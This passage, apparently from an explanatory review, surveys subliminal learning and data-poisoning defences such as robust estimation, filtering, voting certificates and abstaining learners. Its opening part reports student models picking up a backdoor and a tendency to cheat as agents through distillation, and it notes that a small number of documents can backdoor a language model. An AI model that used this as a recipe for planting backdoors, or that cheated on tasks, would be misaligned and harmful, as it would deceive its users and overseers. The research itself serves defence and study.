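Other researchers have reproduced the effect, but it varies widely. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the original finding and reports a larger effect in Qwen than in Google's Gemma, and essentially none in Mistral's Ministral. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes eight new training tasks, all of which transmitted at least some preferences. When the task was to summarise text, the student almost always picked up a preference for whales but never one for giraffes.

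A teacher's preferences can pass to a student through paraphrased text as well as through numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary text, and the experimenters removed paraphrases that hinted at its favourite animal. Two of five preferences still passed strongly to the student, two passed weakly and one had no significant effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may also pick up traits related to the teacher's, and that the same groups of related traits recur across different models and kinds of data.

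More recent experiments have transferred abilities and harmful behaviour to student models. According to *Beyond Owls* (2026), students became better at counting letters, acquired a backdoor and became more likely to cheat when acting as agents, though small changes to the experiment could prevent the transfer.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model with a trait scored a student model's answers, and training made the student's high-scoring answers more likely. The student received no text from this judge, but some traits still passed to it through the scores. The transfer disappeared when the experimenters removed the differences between this judge's scores and those of a judge without the trait. They also detected no transfer when they used other training data or another model to give the judge the same preference.

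## What a learner can do to protect itself

The language models in the poisoning experiments learned from every training example as if it were true. A learner that expects some false examples can do better by answering disputed cases at random, allowing for the seller's motives or averaging several predictors. It can also limit the influence of false examples, or work out which of its conclusions those examples could have changed.

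### Why the median is safer than the mean

Suppose the buyer wants to know the average thickness of a type of cable. A single false measurement can change the mean by any amount, but the median, the middle value when the measurements are in order, is much harder to change.

For example, if the thicknesses follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 mm and a standard deviation of 1 mm, and the seller adds 100 enormous values to 900 genuine ones, the median of the file is 10.14 mm. About 56% of the genuine measurements fall below that value. Larger false values would not move the median further.

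An estimate's *breakdown point* is the share of the data that a deceiver must control to make the estimate arbitrarily wrong. It is zero for the mean and one half for the median. But false data can still cause a small error in the median that more data can't remove, and the median estimates the mean only if the honest measurements are roughly symmetrical.

The same idea doesn't help the buyer with the padded test file, because most of the records at 0.5 tonnes, the only load that matters, are false.

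### False records that look ordinary

The median also loses its advantage when each record contains many measurements. Suppose each reel has 400 independent measurements, each scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The seller forges a tenth of the records and enters 1 for every measurement. Neither the single values nor the whole record looks odd, because the record lies √400, or 20, from the centre, like a typical genuine record. Yet the forgeries move the mean by 0.1 in every measurement, which adds up to a distance of 2. Taking the median of each measurement separately is worse, with a total error of about 2.8.

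Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, point out that with *d* measurements and a corruption rate of η, the mean can be wrong by about η√*d* even after the learner removes the obvious outliers. The statistician John Tukey had proposed a version of the median in 1975 that avoids this problem, but it is hard to compute. Diakonikolas and colleagues found a fast method whose error doesn't grow with the number of measurements. It is a *filter* that repeats three steps:

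1. Find the direction in which the records vary most. A direction here is a weighted sum of the measurements.
2. If they vary about as much as honest records would, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, remove the records that lie too far out in that direction, and start again.

In the example, a record's score along this direction is the sum of its 400 measurements divided by 20. The scores of genuine records have a variance of 1, but the forged records all score 20, which raises the variance of the whole file to about 37. The filter can then easily remove the forged records.

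A seller can escape the filter only by settling for a small shift in the mean, however cleverly the records are forged. To move the mean by a distance δ, false records making up a share η of the data must lie about δ/η away in some direction, which adds roughly δ²/η to the variance. If a tenth of the records are false, moving the mean by 2 adds about 40 to the variance, while moving it by 0.1 adds only 0.1.

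Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, tested the filter on artificial data with 100 to 400 measurements per record and a corruption rate of 10%. It did almost as well as the mean of the genuine records alone, while the errors of simpler methods grew with the number of measurements. But the filter needed careful tuning. In many realistic cases, a direct implementation of the original algorithm removed no outliers.

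The filter can also remove genuine records. In another test, the team added false records to genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans. Plotting the genuine data in two dimensions gives a rough map of Europe, which the false records destroyed and the filter mostly restored. But the filter also removed some genuine records, especially those of people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The data included only four people from Turkey, so their records counted as outliers.

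The learner must also know roughly how much honest records vary, and the share of false records must be small. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) describes a version that requires a corruption rate below 1/12. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) uses filtering for problems where only a few measurements matter and assumes a rate of at most 1/18.

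A learner can't eliminate all error when a deceiver can replace any records. This limit doesn't apply in the same way when the deceiver must choose the corruption without seeing the random noise in the measurements. For this weaker deceiver, *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (2026) gives an algorithm that estimates the true mean as accurately as the learner wants, given enough data, even though a fixed small share of the data is false.

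### When the corruption rate is unknown

Most robust methods require the learner to set an upper limit on the corruption rate. If the limit is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the guarantee is needlessly weak. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022) show in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* that the learner can avoid this problem by running the method several times with different limits and comparing the answers.

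| Assumed limit | Estimated thickness | Margin of error if the limit is right |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 10.5 mm | 1.6 mm |
| 8% | 10.2 mm | 0.8 mm |
| 4% | 10.1 mm | 0.4 mm |
| 2% | 11.5 mm | 0.2 mm |

In this invented example, the estimates for 2% and 4% differ by 1.4 mm, but their margins add up to only 0.6 mm. They can't both be right, so the buyer rejects the 2% limit. The estimate for 4% is compatible with those for 8% and 16%, so the buyer uses it. Jain and colleagues proved that the error is at most about three times what the learner could have guaranteed if it had known the rate.

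The method fails if the buyer doesn't know how much honest reels vary either. A file might list 900 reels at 10 mm and 100 at 30 mm. Perhaps every reel is 10 mm thick and the seller invented the 30 mm measurements, or perhaps a tenth of the reels really are that thick and the average is 12 mm. Jain and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no method can handle both unknowns.

In practice, a poor guess at the share of false data may do little harm. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) reports tests in which 20% of the data were false and the assumed rate ranged from 1% to 46%. Most methods performed almost the same at every assumed rate, though one got worse when the assumed rate was too low.

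It is much harder for the learner to know how accurate its estimate is. Suppose the buyer knows only that at most 5% of the measurements are false, and wants a range that almost certainly contains the true mean. If the buyer knew that the data were clean, the width of this range would shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of measurements. Yuetian Luo and Chao Gao proved that otherwise it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log *n*), even if all the data happen to be clean. To halve the width, a buyer with 1,000 measurements would then need about a trillion, compared with 4,000 if the data were known to be clean. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to records with many measurements, and gave evidence that finding the best range for such records takes an impractical amount of computing.

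### When most of the data are false

If half or more of the records may be false, the learner can't reliably return a single answer, because a deceiver could supply a complete second data set as consistent as the real one. But Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) showed in *Learning from Untrusted Data* that the learner can often still return a short list of answers, at least one of which is approximately right. This is called *list-decodable learning*.

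Suppose the buyer's measurements fall into three equal groups, around 8, 10 and 12 mm, and the buyer knows only that at least a third of the records are genuine. Any of the groups could be the genuine one, so the buyer lists all three. The list stays short because each false group must be large enough to pass for the genuine data. If a fraction α of the records is genuine, there can be only about 1/α separate groups. False records that don't form such a group are easier to dismiss, and false records close to the genuine ones can't bias the answer much.

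A few trusted records can then settle the choice. If genuine reels have a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, a buyer who measures one reel and picks the nearest candidate will be right at least 95% of the time. In general, choosing among *m* candidates takes on the order of log *m* trusted records. Charikar and colleagues call combining a large untrusted data set with a small trusted one the *semi-verified* model. It suits buyers who can afford either a few careful tests or many doubtful ones.

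Under their original guarantee, when α is at most one half, even the best estimate on the list may be off by about 1/√α standard deviations, ignoring logarithmic factors. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) shows how to produce lists that contain a much more accurate estimate, so a learner can use a few trusted records to choose an accurate final answer.

### Many sources, some of them dishonest

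The buyer may know which records came from the same person, even without knowing whom to trust. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, showed how much this helps. Their example is a phone keyboard that learns from millions of users which word people meant when they made a typo. Each user provides too little data to learn from alone, and some may be trying to embarrass the company.

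In the cable example, suppose many customers each test 100 reels and report how many held a certain load. If half of all reels hold it, most honest customers will report between 40 and 60, so a dishonest customer who reports 100 will stand out. To avoid suspicion, that customer has to report something like 60, which moves the overall average only a fifth as far as a report of 100 would.

Qiao and Valiant proved that if a share η of the sources are dishonest and each source supplies *k* examples, the learner can get its error down to the order of

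η/√*k*.

No method can do substantially better, even with infinitely many sources. Increasing the number of examples per source from one to 100 therefore cuts the unavoidable error to about a tenth. Any slight differences among the honest sources add to the error.

The original theorem requires fewer than one source in 900 to be dishonest, and its main algorithm takes time that grows exponentially with the number of possible results. Later papers, including *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) and *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020), give faster algorithms. But all of these methods depend on the dishonest share of the sources staying small, so a seller who can pose as hundreds of customers can defeat them.

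### Votes that a few examples can't overturn

These methods guarantee that a learner is accurate on average, which doesn't much help someone who needs one particular answer to be right. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides a guarantee for each prediction. The method splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines the models' predictions by vote.

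Suppose a learner splits its training data into 50 parts and trains one model on each, and 35 models label a photograph "cat" while 15 label it "dog". Adding or removing an example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. After nine such changes, "cat" still wins by at least 26 to 24. The learner can therefore certify that no nine additions or removals could have changed this answer. Replacing or altering an example counts as two changes, because it may affect two parts.

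The certificate is valid only if each example can influence at most one model. An example's assignment to a part of the data must therefore depend only on the example itself, or a deceiver could reassign all the others by adding one record. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026), which applies such votes to programs inferred from examples, describes a less obvious mistake. If the learner builds its vocabulary from possibly false examples during training, one false example can influence several models, which invalidates the certificate.

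Splitting the data also makes each model less accurate, because it learns from fewer examples. Levine and Feizi tested their method on collections of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10).

| Data set | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Changes that leave at least half of the test images correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
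| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

The last column gives the most additions or removals that would still leave at least half of the test images correctly labeled. For CIFAR-10, this is less than 0.02% of the training data. With more parts, each false example affects a smaller share of the votes, but on CIFAR-10 the individual models became so inaccurate that the guarantee got worse.

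The guarantee is much stronger if the deceiver can change only labels. Each model can then learn general features from all the images and use only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, and at least half of the test images would still be classified correctly after 392 label changes. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates exactly how many label changes a prediction can withstand, while earlier certificates gave only a safe minimum.

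Voting may be close to the best possible defence of this kind. According to the *lethal dose conjecture*, if the best learner needs *n* clean examples to get a case right, then a training set of *N* examples can tolerate only on the order of *N*/*n* false ones. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that, if the conjecture is true, a vote among such learners comes within a constant factor of this limit.

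Researchers have extended these certificates to other kinds of learner. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) covers networks of linked items, which aren't independent of one another. *CARVY-FL* (2026) covers models that many people train together without pooling their data, and its votes come from groups of contributors. Many other defences for such models look for unusual contributions, so an attacker can evade them by making false contributions look normal. The voting certificate requires only that the number of malicious contributors be limited.

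*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies certificates to language models, including to agents' choices of software tools when 0.5% of the training data are false. In one setting, more than 90% of the outputs tested remained certified against nine poisoned examples. Running many models takes a lot of computation, and training only part of each one saves time but weakens the guarantee. Nine examples is also far fewer than the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining.

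### Answering only where the data settle the matter

A certificate from a vote shows that false examples didn't change the answer, but not that the answer is correct. A learner that always outputs "holds" would get a perfect certificate. Balcan and colleagues therefore designed *robustly reliable* learners, which certify that an answer is correct. Each answer comes with a corruption rate and is correct as long as the target is among the learner's hypotheses and the actual corruption rate is no higher.

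The buyer can work out these rates by counting. For example, in the file of 1,000 records where the seller changed 51 breakages at 0.5 tonnes to "held", the buyer finds, for each load, the best-fitting rule among those that give the opposite answer. A rule that disagrees with 151 records can be the target only if at least 151 records are false.

| Load | Answer | Right if no more than this many records are false |
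|---|---|---|
| 0.3 tonnes | holds | 250 |
| 0.4 tonnes | holds | 150 |
| 0.5 tonnes | holds | 50 |
| 0.6 tonnes | breaks | 148 |
| 0.7 tonnes | breaks | 248 |

The answer at 0.5 tonnes is wrong, but this doesn't violate the guarantee, because 51 records are false. A buyer who thinks up to 100 records might be false would accept the other answers and decline to answer at 0.5 tonnes. The seller can no longer mislead this buyer, but can still stop them from reaching a conclusion.

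The method also gives some protection against backdoors. If only five records suggest that cables with purple tags are stronger, the answer for those cables is right only if no more than four records are false.

Balcan and colleagues proved that no learner with this guarantee can answer confidently in more cases. To find the best rule that labels a given load "breaks", the learner can add many copies of that load with that label to its training data and minimise disagreements as usual. But it must retrain for every new case, which is impractical for a large model.

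A more basic problem is that a learner with a rich set of hypotheses will nearly always find two rules that fit the whole sample but disagree about a new case, and then it has to abstain. Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, address this by assuming that the target is fairly simple. For instance, the buyer might allow rules that switch between "holds" and "breaks" any number of times as the load rises. Any rule that fits the honest file but predicts "holds" at 0.75 tonnes needs at least three switches. The buyer can then say that the cable breaks at 0.75 tonnes, provided that every record is true and the target has fewer than three switches. At 0.45 tonnes, a rule with a single switch can fit the file and give either answer, so the buyer abstains. Blum and Saless also found ways to avoid retraining for some kinds of rule.

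### Evidence that the deceiver can't reach

A buyer who declines to answer at 0.5 tonnes can find out which rule is right with one honest test at that load. If the buyer chose loads at random, it would take 44 tests to be 99% sure of including that one. A buyer who is certain that the cable has a single breaking point could ignore the seller's file and find that point with four tests, halving the range of possible loads each time.

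The seller must not be able to influence these tests. For example, the buyer should get the reels from an ordinary dealer, in case the seller sends unusually strong ones. Balcan and colleagues also studied learners that choose which cases to have labelled, where a deceiver can corrupt only the labels they receive. A buyer who chooses the loads but lets the seller run the tests faces this kind of deceiver.

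Testing becomes expensive when reels differ. The buyer would need nearly 400 tests to estimate, to within five percentage points and with 95% confidence, the share of reels that hold 0.5 tonnes. It may then be cheaper to use a large untrusted file and use the trusted tests only to check it.

Knowing where each record came from also helps, although it doesn't show whether the record is true. If the buyer catches the seller supplying one false record, they can discard everything else the seller supplied. They can also give each supplier one vote, so that 111 false records from the seller count no more than one. However, a record's history also has to include the instrument that produced it, because when the seller tampers with the buyer's load gauge, every false record comes from the buyer's own honest tester.

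Two sources are independent only if the same person couldn't have corrupted both. Three dealers who copied their figures from the seller count as one source, so their agreement doesn't confirm the figures. If independent sources disagree about 0.5 tonnes, the buyer learns that something is wrong, but needs a trusted test or an honest majority to find out which is right.

Tests for false records cannot catch a seller who only removes true ones. A filter may even help this seller, because if a few inconvenient records remain, they may look like outliers, as the four people from Turkey did. A certificate from a vote covers removed examples, but a vote among 50 models can certify at most about 25 changes, and the seller removed 100.

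Abstention works better here. Both rules fit the remaining records perfectly, so a robustly reliable learner won't answer at 0.5 tonnes, even if it assumes that nobody has tampered with the file. The buyer can also agree with the seller on a list of loads before testing begins, much as medical researchers register their trials in advance. Then the seller can't drop the results at 0.5 tonnes without leaving an obvious gap.
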